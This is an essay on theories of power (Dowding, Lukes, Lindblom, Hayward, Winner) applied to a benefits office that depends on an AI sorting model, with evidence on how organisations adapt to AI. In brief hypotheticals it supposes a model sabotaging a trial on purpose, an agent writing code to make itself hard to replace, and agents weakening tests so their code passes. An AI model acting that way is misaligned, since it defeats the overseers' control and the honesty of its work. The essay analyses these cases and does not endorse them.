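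He also warned against what he called the blame fallacy, the assumption that if some people are powerless, others must be stopping them. They may instead face a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain by acting together but nobody gains by acting alone. Dowding thought fear for their jobs may have put the people of Gary in this position. They needed pollution controls throughout the United States, so that no town would lose out by having them, and Gary could not achieve that alone. He attributed the difference between Gary and East Chicago largely to accidents of personality, such as East Chicago having a public attorney who could have earned more in private practice.

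Benefits offices could be in a similar position. One office that insists on redacted files may end up with a worse model, but fifty offices that insist together would have a much better chance of getting one that works. The provider gains from their failure to organise even if it has done nothing to cause it.

Dowding does not treat every anticipated reaction as luck, however. He wrote that capitalists seldom need to intervene in politics partly because they are lucky, and partly because politicians may fear that they will. Under his test, a powerful group can respond when someone challenges its interests, but a group that is only lucky cannot. If the benefits office adopts its privacy rule and the provider can do nothing about it, the provider was only lucky before. If the managers shelved the rule because the provider could cut them off and they feared it would, Dowding would have grounds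 to say the provider had power in reserve.

### Does an AI system differ from the weather?

Farmers plan around rain, harvesting early when the forecast is bad and giving up crops they would have liked to grow. Rain probably affects their decisions more than most governments do, but it has no political power over them, because it has no preference about the harvest and nobody can bargain with it or hold it responsible. Rain is not even lucky by Barry's definitions, because luck means getting what one wants, as a tarpaulin merchant does when it rains.

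The provider resembles the merchant, since it benefits when offices arrange their work around its product. It is less obvious whether the sorting model resembles the rain. The model's behaviour depends on what the office does, because it may sort full files well and redacted files badly. But soil also responds to what farmers do, and it has no power over farmers who limit grazing to protect it. The office's adjustments also help to keep the model in use, whereas a farmer's plans don't affect whether it rains. But a variety of wheat spreads because farmers drain and fertilise fields to suit it, and it has no power over them either.

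A more important difference is that people make the model and can change it. If the farmers relied on a reservoir instead of rain, they would have to plan around the decisions of the company that controlled the sluice gates. A dry summer would then be a political matter, even though water from a reservoir has no more power than water from a cloud. The sorting model is closer to the reservoir than to the rain. Its provider can retrain it to read redacted files, refuse to retrain it, or withdraw it, so the managers would be wrong to treat its present limits as facts of nature.

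This difference matters for the provider's power, but it gives the model none. The model would have power only if it chose its outputs for their effect on the office. The comparison with weather holds because rain does not fall harder to make farmers cut their hay early. It would fail if a model botched a trial on purpose to defeat the privacy rule. Jack Nagel defined power by an actor's preferences over outcomes, so under his definition too, we would have to find a preference behind the bad sorting before crediting the model with power.

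### Voters, owners of capital and the word "luck"

Barry disagreed with Dowding's use of his distinction. In *Capitalists Rule OK?* (2002) he argued that anyone who grants voters power over politicians must grant it to owners of capital too. Politicians avoid unpopular policies because they expect to lose votes, and few voters have to do anything in the meantime. They also avoid policies that might drive investment away, because a weak economy could cost them the next election. Lukes and Haglund spell out that owners of capital constrain politicians by carrying on their normal business, without any political motive.

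Voters and investors differ in purpose and legitimacy, since elections exist so that voters can dismiss a government, whereas investors only want a profit. This difference does not show that politicians have less to fear from investors. Barry's argument is therefore strong against anyone who calls the public powerful and business merely lucky. A consistent sceptic could still deny that either has power, but would then have to give up Friedrich's explanation of how the public restrained the Foreign Office. Dowding answered Barry in *Resources, power and systematic luck* (2003) and has continued to use the term.

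Lukes and Haglund's more basic objection is that luck explains nothing. They argue that attributing an advantage to chance, destiny, fate or an act of God is "declining to provide such explanation", and that calling luck systematic stretches the word's meaning too far. A single lottery win may be luck, but if outcomes match a group's interests year after year, Lukes and Haglund want to know what sustains the match.

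Lukes and Haglund think that Dowding misses the answer because he looks at one moment. A favourable position that seems arbitrary today may be the result of earlier struggles and laws. They point to the Scandinavian countries, whose different distribution of income and welfare suggests that how much power capitalists have is partly a political choice. They argue that calling the result luck treats inequality as if it were not a political matter.

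They also argue that collective action problems are sometimes partly caused by those who benefit from them. American companies can make it hard for workers to form a union, because the laws against sacking organisers are weak and the company can usually afford to prolong a dispute. A provider might do something similar on a small scale, for example by writing contracts that forbid offices to share their test results. The provider would then be partly responsible for the offices' failure to organise.

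Dowding has a fair answer to the charge that luck explains nothing. In his account, people's resources, preferences and difficulties in acting together explain the outcome, and "luck" only labels the position of those who benefit. He told Boag that luck is not simply chance, since most people would think someone who wins a million dollars at a thousand to one luckier than someone who wins a thousand dollars at ten million to one. He agreed with Lukes that power and privilege reproduce themselves, but insisted that people deliberately preserving an advantage call for a different remedy from a process that works without anyone's awareness. This is a good reason to keep the distinction. If a provider threatens offices that redact their files, a regulator can forbid the threats, but a ban would achieve nothing if the offices were only failing to coordinate.

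Still, the word does some harm. An official who hears that a provider is lucky has little reason to ask how it came to be so. Lukes and Haglund cite the economist Brian Arthur, who identified four processes that can lock people into a technology:

- High set-up costs give users a reason to stay with what they have already bought.
- Users get better at working with it, which raises the return from continuing.
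- It becomes more attractive as more people adopt it.
- People expect it to prevail and act in ways that make it prevail.

None of these requires a conspiracy, but each starts with somebody's decision to buy, train or standardise. Somebody could also have decided differently.

A beneficiary may even have worked for its luck. The subtitle of Hindmoor and McGeechan's *Luck, Systematic Luck and Business Power* (2013) asks whether business owes everything to luck or is in fact "trying hard to get what it wants without trying". A provider could spend years offering free training to public officials and lobbying for a standard claim form that suits its model. If offices later adopt the form without being asked, an observer who looks only at that decision will see luck. An investigation therefore has to examine what happened before the decision.

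Advantages of this sort can also shrink. In *Structural Power and the Politics of Bank Capital Regulation in the UK*, Hindmoor and Bell examine the much tighter capital requirements that Britain imposed on banks after the 2008 financial crisis, despite the banks' fierce opposition. They argue that the structural power of business had fallen because state leaders had changed their ideas, institutions within the state had changed, and the politics of banking had become more open.

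By Dowding's test, though, some of the banks' earlier success may have been luck, since they responded to a challenge and lost. The evidence does not clearly favour either description, because a change in leaders' beliefs can both deprive a bank of sympathetic officials and make its threats less frightening. Either way, a provider's advantage at the benefits office depends partly on what officials think they can do without, and they may change their minds.

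### When the beneficiary is a machine

Barry's comparison between voters and owners of capital applies almost unchanged to AI providers. The providers' managers choose what to support and withdraw, and offices adjust to the choices they expect. The comparison does not extend to the sorting model, because nothing in the example suggests that the model can decide to do something else, as voters and investors can. Similarly, a drought has no power over politicians, even though they fear one before an election and may build reservoirs to avoid it.

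Lukes and Haglund keep Lukes's view that power needs neither intention nor action, and add that it need not satisfy the wants of whoever has it. A judge exercises power in sentencing a defendant, although the judge's personal wishes should be irrelevant. But Lukes and Haglund also require the powerful to be capable of affecting other people's interests and responsible for doing so. The sorting model meets only the first requirement. It can harm a claimant by sending an urgent case to the wrong queue, but nobody could sensibly hold it responsible. Someone who believed that a more advanced AI agent could understand reasons and answer for its conduct would find Lukes and Haglund's definition easier to extend to that agent than Dowding's, which also requires the agent to want something.

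Their argument about history applies no matter who benefits. Even if the office's present dependence on the model serves no company's purposes, somebody bought the model, let the experienced clerks leave and stopped maintaining the old filing system. Officials who compare their dependence to the weather overlook that people made these decisions.

The possibility that a beneficiary tried hard in advance is harder to rule out for an AI agent than for a sorting model. Suppose an agent writes much of the office's other software, and two years later the managers find that only the same agent can maintain it. If the agent wrote the code that way to become hard to replace, it has done what Hindmoor and McGeechan's subtitle describes, and the result isn't luck. If it merely had an odd programming style, the managers would be just as dependent on it, but only the company that sells the agent would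 be lucky.

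## Power held by providers, or by nobody

Someone can accept that the benefits office gave up its privacy rule because of the sorting model and still deny that the model has power over anyone. The power may belong to the people who own, supply or deploy the model. Or the office may face a structural constraint, a limit that arises from many people's conduct and that no single agent controls. A regulator would know whom to summon if the provider held the power, but if nobody holds it, the office could change providers and still give up the same rule.

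### Markets that punish automatically

The political scientist Charles Lindblom explained how business can restrain a government without threatening it. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), he pointed out that companies make many of the decisions the public depends on, such as where to build, what technology to use and how many people to hire. As Blokland explains in *Politics is no Match for Business*, a government cannot order companies to invest, so it has to offer them inducements. It can't ignore them either, because a recession or high unemployment may bring it down. Officials who understand this will consider how each policy affects business, and Lindblom wrote that they do not have to be "bribed, duped, or pressured" into doing so.

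In a 1982 article, Lindblom compared the market to a prison. *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly 2007) summarises the article's argument that many reforms automatically trigger unemployment or a sluggish economy. If a government doubled the minimum wage overnight, some employers would probably cut jobs and others would move abroad. Each might be thinking only of its own wage bill, but together they would produce the result that officials had feared. Barry relies on the same mechanism in claiming that owners of capital restrain politicians much as voters do.

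"Punishment" is a metaphor here. The employers Lindblom describes need not want anything from the government, unlike a party that uses a sanction in Bachrach and Baratz's sense. Officials still anticipate a reaction, as in Friedrich's rule, but it is the combined reaction of thousands of companies rather than that of a person or a group with a common aim.

Something similar could happen if a ministry told every benefits office to redact its files. The provider might calculate that retraining the model would cost more than the contracts were worth, and move its engineers to a product for insurers. The model would stop improving, claims would pile up and voters would blame the minister. A minister who foresaw this could drop the plan without hearing from the provider.

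Lindblom thought that business had other means of influence besides this mechanism. Reviewing his book for The New York Review of Books in 1978, Michael Walzer noted that businessmen also threaten to perform poorly if they don't get what they want, and that they spend heavily on politics. Mobil Oil paid for a newspaper advertisement attacking Lindblom's arguments. Blokland's example is Tesla's car factory in the German state of Brandenburg. Officials there welcomed the company and took on many tasks for it, including drawing up new zoning plans and moving a railway station two kilometres. Tesla still complained to a court that German permit rules were too slow. An investigator who looks only for automatic effects would miss this ordinary lobbying.

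### The share fall of November 5, 2026

The US midterm elections of November 2026 gave investors a reason to consider what politicians might do to the AI industry. Democrats won both houses of Congress. Voters in ten states also considered 41 ballot measures on data centres, the large computing sites that AI companies need, and backed some form of restriction or ban in all but one (Mollman, 2026, *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers*). In Texas, where companies plan to build about a quarter of new American AI infrastructure, the Democrat Gina Hinojosa won the governorship after promising an "immediate moratorium" on data centres until the state legislature protected residents (Bickerton, 2026, *Texas hits brakes on data centers*).

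Two days after the vote, the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite share index fell 5.5 per cent. According to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026), investors feared that the Democratic victory would stall construction of AI infrastructure. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk around 30 per cent of the data centre capacity expected in 2028.

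As in Lindblom's account, nobody had to organise the fall. Investors sold for their own reasons, before Hinojosa had taken office or signed anything. They were forecasting what governors would do, and governors could now forecast what investors would do next. Lindblom described business and government adjusting to each other largely by anticipating each other's interests.

But the timing makes it harder to read the fall as a verdict on the election. Gioino (2026) points out in *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* that share prices in general had jumped the day before.

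| Day | S&P 500 | Dow Jones | AI-related shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, November 4 | up 1.6% | up 3% | Nvidia down 3%; the power company Vistra down 14% |
| Thursday, November 5 | down 4.4% | down 3.4% | Nvidia down 9%; an index of chip companies down 12% |
| Friday, November 6 | up 0.3% | down 0.5% | The Nasdaq Composite up 1.1% |

Companies that supply data centres had already lost value on the Wednesday, which supports the idea that investors feared a moratorium. But investors were also worried because interest rates had risen, smaller AI companies were struggling to borrow, and many people doubted that the industry's enormous spending would pay off. The Nasdaq had dropped by more than 500 points on four other days since mid-October. Some of Thursday's losses followed weak results from technology companies. The election probably contributed to the fall, but these figures can't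 show how much.

Even a fall in share prices caused entirely by the election would not yet be a punishment in Lindblom's sense. Prices drop when investors expect lower profits, and a moratorium that worked as intended would lower the profits of companies that build data centres. Shareholders bore that loss, not the government of Texas. Lindblom's mechanism would begin to affect the state if construction jobs and tax revenue went elsewhere and voters blamed the governor.

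There was also no sign of the reversal that Friedrich's test requires. MarketWatch's *What the governor-elect of Texas* (2026) quotes Hinojosa, the day after the fall, saying that data centres were not ruled out but that Texas needed to stop until it had protections in place. Hinojosa had set the same condition in July, so this was not a new concession, although it sounds milder than "immediate moratorium". Investors may have more influence on the details of a Texas bill, where a concession would be harder to notice.

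### Why Lukes wants someone to be responsible

Thousands of investors can sell without any of them controlling the result, so it is not obvious that anyone exercised power on November 5. In their 2008 dialogue *Nobody to Shoot?*, Hayward and Lukes disagree about cases like this. Both think social arrangements can unjustly limit what people can do, but Lukes wants to reserve the word "power" for agents, meaning individuals or organised groups, while Hayward would also apply it to structural constraints.

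Lukes begins by asking why anyone needs the concept of power. The philosopher Peter Morriss had given three reasons. People want to know who can affect their plans (Barry's example is the CIA, which needs to know whom to bribe), whom to praise or blame, and how far a society leaves its citizens at the mercy of others. Lukes thinks we locate power partly to assign responsibility. He therefore attributes power to agents who could have acted differently and made a difference, and not to those who had no alternative and merely passed on the pressures around them.

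Lukes worries that powerful people will escape responsibility by blaming the system. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the US Defense Secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, said that the Constitution made state and local officials the first responders. But a Michigan sheriff sent help without waiting for formal requests, although his governor had asked him to wait. Lukes uses the contrast to show that people dispute where structural limits lie, and that those who claim to be powerless may have more choice than they admit.

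A manager at the benefits office might tell a claimant that the system needs the whole medical letter. On Lukes's account, the claimant should ask who could change this requirement. The provider could retrain the model, the director could order a trial on redacted files, and the minister could pay for clerks to read the letters. Lukes accepts that officials can be politically responsible for solving a problem they did not cause, so a minister who inherited the model would still have to answer for it.

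Lazar (2024) similarly argues in *Automatic Authorities* that if the people who design or deploy an AI system effectively control it, they hold the power it helps them exercise. In the benefits example, this means that the office has power over claimants because it decides what happens to the claims in each queue, and the provider has power over the office because it can alter or withdraw the model.

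But Lazar allows that a system may exercise power itself if it has learned its own behaviour and works too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to control effectively. He thinks that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude already exercise power over their users. His exception depends heavily on what counts as control. The provider of the sorting model can't predict how it will sort every letter, but it can retrain the model or switch it off. That probably gives the provider enough control to remain responsible for a lasting pattern, such as poor sorting of redacted files, even if nobody could have foreseen a particular mistake.

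However, the company named in the contract may not have the most control. Herrera (2026) argues in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* that power over AI lies with those who control finance, computing infrastructure, cloud platforms and technical standards, as well as with those who own models. He draws on the political economist Susan Strange's idea of structural power, the ability to shape the framework within which others act. Herrera does not test his conceptual framework, but it fits a common commercial arrangement. The benefits office's provider might rent its computers from one company and build its product on another company's model. If the second company retired that model, the provider would have to change the office's service.

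### Institutions that anticipate people

Those who deploy AI can also gain power by using it to make forecasts. Tumin and Edelmann (2025), in *The Age of Pre-emptive Power*, argue that AI helps institutions predict what is likely to happen and shape the outcome in advance. An institution has what they call anticipatory influence when its systems shape the information and options that other people see. It has pre-emptive power once it can also act on its forecasts. Its systems predict events and rank them by importance, recommend interventions, put resources and rules in place, and trigger prepared actions when certain conditions arise. As a result, a patient or a trader may have fewer options without knowing that others existed.

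Suppose the sorting model predicts which claimants will appeal if the office refuses them. The office could send those claims to its most experienced caseworkers and give everyone else a quicker, rougher decision. It would then gain by anticipating the claimants' behaviour, whereas in the privacy example it gives something up because it anticipates a reaction from the model or its provider. Friedrich attributed influence to the party whose reaction others anticipate, while Tumin and Edelmann attribute power to the party that anticipates it.

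The two can occur in the same office. Managers who rely on forecasts of appeals have another reason not to disrupt the arrangement that produces them, so the office's greater power over claimants could make it more dependent on its provider. Tumin and Edelmann do not examine this possibility. Their discussion paper uses examples to illustrate the concept and does not measure how often institutions act this way.

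They also write that AI-enabled systems exercise influence continuously once people deploy them, but they trace that influence back to human choices. They want investigators to ask, much as Lukes probably would, who chose the system's objectives and data, who set the thresholds for intervention, who designed the way to override it, and who remains accountable when it goes wrong.

### Housing without a culprit

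*Nobody to Shoot?* takes its title from a scene in John Steinbeck's novel *The Grapes of Wrath*. A tenant farmer threatens to shoot the tractor driver who is about to knock down his shack. The driver says his orders come from the bank, which gets its orders from the East. When the farmer asks whom he can shoot, the driver replies that there may be nobody. A claimant who objected to the use of medical letters could likewise go from the caseworker to the director, then to the provider and the company behind its model.

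Hayward's main example comes from Lukes, who used housing in older American cities to distinguish power from structure. A landlord who refuses to rent to black tenants has power over them, and so does an official who could fix a housing problem but fails to. But Lukes calls a shortage structural, and attributes power to no one, to the extent that it results from many renters, buyers and lenders pursuing their own interests without coordination.

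Hayward replies that this leaves out much of what harmed poor and black residents. During the twentieth century, industry left many older cities, and middle-class white families moved to the suburbs. Most of these families wanted good services and low taxes, and few people would blame any one of them for moving. But together they eroded the cities' tax base just as large numbers of African Americans were arriving from the rural South and needed affordable homes.

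Nobody coordinated this, but Hayward insists it was not inevitable. Governments and businesses had invested in suburbs instead of cities. Each municipality could set its own land-use rules and spend its taxes only on its own residents, which encouraged wealthier people to keep collective problems outside their town's boundary. Local officials had to compete with neighbouring towns for investment and affluent residents, and the people their zoning rules kept out could not vote in their elections.

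Hayward's history of federal mortgage insurance shows how power can turn into structural constraint. From the New Deal until the early 1960s, the Federal Housing Administration insured nearly a third of new American housing, but less than 2 per cent of the mortgages it insured went to African Americans. Lukes's approach works well for this period, because identifiable officials wrote and applied the rules. But by backing loans in segregated neighbourhoods, the agency also gave white homeowners a financial interest in keeping those neighbourhoods as they were. By 2008, Hayward writes, no government agency discriminated in mortgage lending or insurance, yet people who were simply protecting the value of their homes helped to maintain the pattern.

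The benefits office's dependence on its model could develop in the same way. By the time the director who bought the model retires, the ministry might rank offices by how many claims they clear, other software companies might have designed their products around the model's output, and new caseworkers might never have read a full file. If the provider went bankrupt, all these people would have reasons to look for another model that worked on unredacted letters. The original provider's decisions would help explain how the dependence began, but not why it continued.

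Hayward claims that structures penalize some actions and reward others, partly through what people expect of one another, not that they determine what people do. A student can be rude to a teacher but risks a bad grade. Similarly, a director can adopt the privacy rule but risks a low place in the ministry's ranking, even if nobody at the ministry objects to privacy. Officials may therefore anticipate a penalty that comes from a rule rather than from anyone's wishes. Applying Friedrich's idea to such cases stretches it, and his test would not detect them because an observer could not trace a reversal to anyone.

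Lukes answers that people can criticise and change a structural constraint without calling it power. He also points out that Hayward's remedies depend on people acting together, which is a form of agency. Hayward responds that if "power" covers only what culprits do, people can defend an unfair arrangement by pointing out that there is no culprit. In 1956 the economist Charles Tiebout defended having many separate local governments by arguing that people could choose among them by moving. Hayward objects that many people could not afford to move. She prefers the philosopher Iris Young's idea of political responsibility, under which everyone who contributes to an outcome shares a duty to help change it, whether or not they are to blame.

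This is partly a dispute over a word, since both want to change housing policy. But the choice of word can affect what an investigator has to prove. Hayward notes that the US Supreme Court under Earl Warren allowed remedies for discrimination where plaintiffs showed a pattern of discriminatory effects, while later courts required evidence of intent. An inquiry that required proof of intent would fail in the case of the sorting model, because the provider had never heard of the draft rule. An inquiry into effects could still compare the privacy that claimants receive in different offices.

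### Aims that change to fit the tool

Hayward's homeowners know what they want, and the structure affects how they pursue it. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner described how the wants themselves can change. He used the term "reverse adaptation" for the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means. For example, an organisation may revise its goal to suit a tool it already has, rather than choosing a goal and then finding a tool to achieve it.

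Suppose the benefits office originally aimed to pay each claimant the right amount and treat everyone with respect. The model makes it easy to count how many claims the office clears within two days, but it produces no figures on respect. In its annual report, the office begins to measure good service by speed. When somebody proposes redacting medical letters, managers reject the idea because it would make the service worse, which is true by the new measure.

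In Emerson's account, the weaker party also changes its values, but Winner's process does not require a stronger party. Both kinds of change hide leverage, because an office that no longer wants a privacy rule will not count shelving it as a loss.

Old policy documents or interviews with long-serving staff might show that the office's aims had changed. That would not prove Winner right, since managers may have learned that claimants care more about prompt payment than about who reads their letters. A survey of claimants would help show whether managers had learned this or had adopted the new goal only because the software could measure it.

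Winner's theory also leaves room for people's decisions. He described large technological organisations that control their markets, influence the politicians who are supposed to regulate them, and look for missions that suit what they can already do. People decide to do these things. If the provider's sales staff had persuaded the ministry to measure speed, they would have helped create the office's new aim, and Lukes could hold them responsible for it.

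### Influence lost without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the most ambitious argument of this kind in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They contend that people could lose most of their influence over the economy, culture and the state "without any coordinated power-seeking" by AI systems. In their view, these institutions serve human interests for two reasons. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The institutions also need human labour and thought to function, so they have a reason to look after people even when nobody makes demands.

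The second reason would weaken if AI did most of the work. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to give its citizens a say. Individual managers might prefer to keep people in charge, but Kulveit and colleagues expect companies with strict human oversight to lose business to companies without it. Richer AI companies could then use their money to influence politics and public opinion, so a government that tried to protect human workers would face growing opposition.

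This is close to Lindblom's reasoning about business, applied to everyone else. In his account, officials defer to companies because officials need investment. By the same logic, officials have reason to respect workers because they need labour and taxes. If officials came to need only investment, workers would lose influence even though they could still vote.

Kulveit and colleagues also describe "anticipatory disinvestment". When people expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to learn it, and employers have less reason to teach it. The benefits office, for example, might stop training caseworkers because it expects a better model in three years. By the time the model arrives, the office will need it, partly because it stopped training people. If the model turns out to be poor, the office will have adapted to a system that never existed, and it will still be short of caseworkers.

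The larger argument is a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that labour's share of US national income has stayed around 60 per cent for more than a century, through several waves of automation. They think AI will be different because it could replace human thinking in almost every task, including the new jobs that displaced workers used to move into. That seems a fair distinction, but it doesn't establish how governments would respond. Norway, for example, has remained a democracy while earning large sums from oil, although it was already a democracy before it found oil.

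Their position also differs from Hayward's. They say that the process needs no plot, but they leave open that some actors would end up with power. Companies could become much stronger along the way, and AI systems might come to control a large share of economic resources.

### Holding someone to account, or changing the arrangement

On Lukes's view, a government should identify the people who could have made a difference and make them answer for what they did. A contract could require the provider to test its model on redacted files, publish the results and give long notice before withdrawing the model. A director who dropped a privacy rule to accommodate the model would have to record the reason, so that claimants could challenge it.

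Lindblom looked for ways to reduce the privilege of business without abolishing markets. He distrusted central planning but noted that governments already shape what companies produce by buying rockets, roads and school buildings from them. A ministry could similarly commission a model that reads redacted letters and let several companies compete to supply it. Lindblom was also willing to consider paying companies to accept stricter regulation. That would probably reduce their opposition, but it would give them another advantage from their privileged position.

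This approach has trouble explaining why the privacy rule might fail under any provider. Providers are under pressure too, since a company that spent money on handling redacted files could lose the contract to a cheaper rival. They also can't always dictate terms, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests. An office that runs a downloaded Chinese model on its own computers may have no provider to hold to account, but its managers could still shelve the rule.

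Hayward would examine the conditions that make shelving the rule attractive. The ministry could require every office to start redacting on the same day, so that none lost its place in the ranking. It could also stop ranking offices by speed alone, or keep enough caseworkers in training to make the model less important. These measures would work without anyone deciding who was to blame. Kulveit and colleagues describe a much larger problem, for which they say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan. They say that making individual AI systems follow their designers' intentions would not be enough to solve it.

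But an account of structural constraint doesn't explain who will carry out the redesign or why they would want to. The ministry created the ranking and could abolish it at any time, so Lukes would say it has power over the offices and should answer for using it badly. The account may also understate a provider's responsibility. If the sales staff had lobbied for a ranking based on speed, a regulator who treated the ranking as nobody's doing would have no reason to investigate them.

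The two explanations lead to different predictions about the benefits office. If the provider is the main obstacle, offices that switch to another company should start adopting privacy rules, even under the old ranking. If the ranking is the main obstacle, switching should make little difference, but a new ranking should bring the rules back even with the same provider. A ministry could check this without running an experiment, since contracts expire and rankings change anyway.

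## Do organisations change data, documents and workflows to suit AI?

Arguments about who holds power over the benefits office matter only if organisations adjust to AI systems in advance. Researchers have found plenty of adjustment among job applicants, listed companies, software developers and government departments, but most of it differs from the shelved privacy rule in some important way. For example, an applicant who rewrites a CV for a hiring algorithm wants to pass its screening, whereas the benefits office needs its model to get the work done.

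An adjustment resembles the privacy case only if people made it before the system failed or anyone made a demand. We also need to know what they would have done otherwise and whether they gave up something they valued, because a change that took only ordinary time and money is upkeep.

### Applying to a machine

The best experiments study people being assessed by AI. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants. In most of them, some participants were told that an AI or algorithm would assess them, and others that a person would. The researchers suspected that people expect AI to reward analysis and overlook intuition, and so describe themselves as more analytical and less intuitive.

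The table shows four of the comparisons. In the last column, *d* is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of answers. A *d* of 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The ranking task uses a different measure, *r*, on which 0.1 is small.

| Participants | Measure | AI assessor | Human assessor | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 278 freelancers applying for a real job | Self-rating from intuitive (1) to analytical (7) | 4.41 | 4.02 | *d* = 0.25 |
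| 513 people imagining a college application | Agreement with statements about working analytically (1 to 7) | 6.00 | 5.59 | *d* = 0.44 |
| 1,166 people, representative of the US, imagining a job application | Reliance on thinking (1) or feeling (7) | 2.54 | 3.00 | *d* = 0.30 |
| 1,789 people trying to join a research pool | Combined rank of four analytical traits among eight (lower is more analytical) | 16 | 18 | *r* = 0.11 |

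Someone who ranked the eight traits with no leaning either way would score 18. The median participant scored 18 when the assessor was human, and leaned towards analysis only when the assessor was the algorithm.

In another study, participants rated their own analytical thinking on a seven-point scale. They averaged 5.42 when nobody was assessing them, 5.60 when a human was and 5.85 when an AI was, so the shift was more than twice as large with an AI as with a human. If an employer had accepted only people who scored above 6, 27 per cent of participants would have qualified under AI assessment but not under human assessment. The researchers chose that cut-off themselves, but other cut-offs gave similar patterns.

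These people were acting on an expectation, as they had not seen the AI reject anyone or been told which qualities it selected for. Goergen and colleagues also surveyed 1,421 people who had taken a recruitment company's game-based test. The company had not told them whether a person or an algorithm was assessing them, but those who more strongly suspected an algorithm said they had adjusted their behaviour more. The correlation was only 0.12 and was based on self-reports.

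Participants may also have been wrong to expect the algorithm to prefer analytical people. When participants wrote down why the algorithm might be good at the opposite of what they expected, they described themselves much as people facing a human did. In a further study, participants wrote down why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotion and intuition, and then presented themselves as less analytical than people facing a human. If an employer's AI has no preference for analytical people, applicants who play up their logic are responding to a reaction they wrongly anticipated.

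The experiments provide the best evidence on this subject of what people would have done without the AI, because participants were randomly assigned to face it or not. But most were online volunteers with little or nothing at stake, and in the study with a real job the researchers could not guarantee random assignment. The harm to applicants is also unclear. Under AI assessment they played down their creativity, risk-taking, effort, and ethical and social considerations, but this result was exploratory and concerns only what they wrote on a form, so it doesn't show that anyone became less ethical.

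In these studies, the employer would be the one relying on the AI, not the applicants. The employer changed nothing and might have hired the wrong people. The results apply only indirectly to the benefits office, whose managers may have equally untested beliefs about what their model can handle. If so, asking them to write down why the model might cope with redacted files would be an easy precaution, though nobody seems to have tried this on managers.

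### Company reports for machine readers

Companies began adjusting to machine readers long before chatbots. Investors increasingly use software to download and analyse the annual and quarterly reports that American listed companies file with a regulator. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, found that companies with more machine readers prepared filings that software could process more easily. They measured machine readership by automated downloads and by how many of a company's shares belonged to investors equipped with AI. Their 2020 working paper, which covered filings from 2003 to 2016, reported that a one standard deviation rise in expected machine downloads was associated with a 0.24 standard deviation rise in machine readability.

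Companies also changed their wording. In 2011 Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list of words that are negative in financial writing. Analysts had previously used general-purpose lists, in which routine accounting terms such as "liability" were classed as negative. Once the new list was public, companies could see which words would lead an algorithm to rate a report as more negative. Cao and colleagues found that measured negative sentiment then fell where machine readership was higher. They used the 2018 release of the language model BERT as a second, similar test.

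Companies needed no instruction from an algorithm or investor to do this. The two release dates make the explanation more convincing, since a general fashion for cheerful prose would not have followed them so closely. However, the researchers could not randomly assign machine readers to companies. Companies with many machine readers may also have better advisers, who would notice a new word list sooner.

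A company that avoids the word "loss" may leave investors less well informed, but it gives up little that it wants, since it would like to look good anyway. Putting tables in a format that software can read is routine maintenance. Here it is the investors who rely on the algorithms, and the company is in much the same position as a job applicant.

Later work on language models has not yet produced a comparable result. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) repeats the finding and argues that generative AI is a more abrupt change, because a model can take in an entire annual report in one pass. It also cites earlier research showing that companies disclosed more detail after a new rule made their information easier to process.

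Bertomeu's model in *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* predicts the opposite for generative AI: companies will withhold more information as AI processing spreads. Investors would normally be suspicious of a company that published no forecast. But if a chatbot sometimes invents a figure, they can't be sure whether the company has disclosed one, and a company with bad news can use that uncertainty to conceal it. Investors who know about such errors also give less weight to what companies do disclose. In the model, companies benefit from the extra withholding and investors lose.

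The study of wording will be difficult to repeat, because many companies now write with AI as well as for it. *More Than Human* found that AI-generated language in earnings calls between 2015 and 2024 was more positive than other language. A researcher who finds a more positive tone in 2026 therefore can't assume that managers chose it to suit an algorithm. Consultants do encourage managers to write for AI. The financial services company DFIN, for example, published advice on *Tailoring Shareholder Materials for AI and Large Language Models* (2026), but a supplier's advice doesn't show how many companies follow it.

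### Instruction files for coding agents

Software projects resemble the benefits office more closely, because many of them use AI to do their own work. A coding agent is an AI system that can read a project's files, change its code and run its tests. New human contributors learn a project's habits when colleagues review their work, but an agent often starts each task without that history. Developers therefore write instruction files for it, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md (after Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code).

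*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) checked 22,854 popular and active projects on the code-hosting site GitHub in October 2026. It found at least one of the two files in 26.3 per cent of them, and in 59.6 per cent of the 89 most popular. An earlier study, *Agent READMEs* (2025), collected 2,303 such files, but only from projects that already used agents, so it could not show how common the practice was. Zarzycki's count shows how many projects have a file, but a project can have one without using an agent much.

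The median set of instructions is 818 words long. Sets typically mix facts about the project with rules for building the software, testing it and describing changes. Only 10.8 per cent of projects cite an incident or other evidence for any instruction, and 74 per cent of individual directives have no stated reason. These shares are approximate because Zarzycki estimated them with AI models, whose topic labels often disagreed with a human reviewer's.

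Developers may also have written some of the other instructions in response to failures they did not record. For example, they may have added "always run the full tests" after an agent broke something. The clearest sign of advance preparation is that 15.8 per cent of the instruction sets bear traces of a command that makes a coding tool draft the instruction file. Developers can run that command before giving the agent any work. But they later edited 82 per cent of those sets, probably in part because of what the agent then did.

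Much of this text would have been useful without AI. Developers also want people to run tests and label their changes consistently, and many projects already had guides for human contributors. Some rules also require the agent to adapt to the project, rather than adapting the project to the agent. For example, 4.9 per cent of files with rules on writing tests forbid the agent to weaken a test so that its code will pass.

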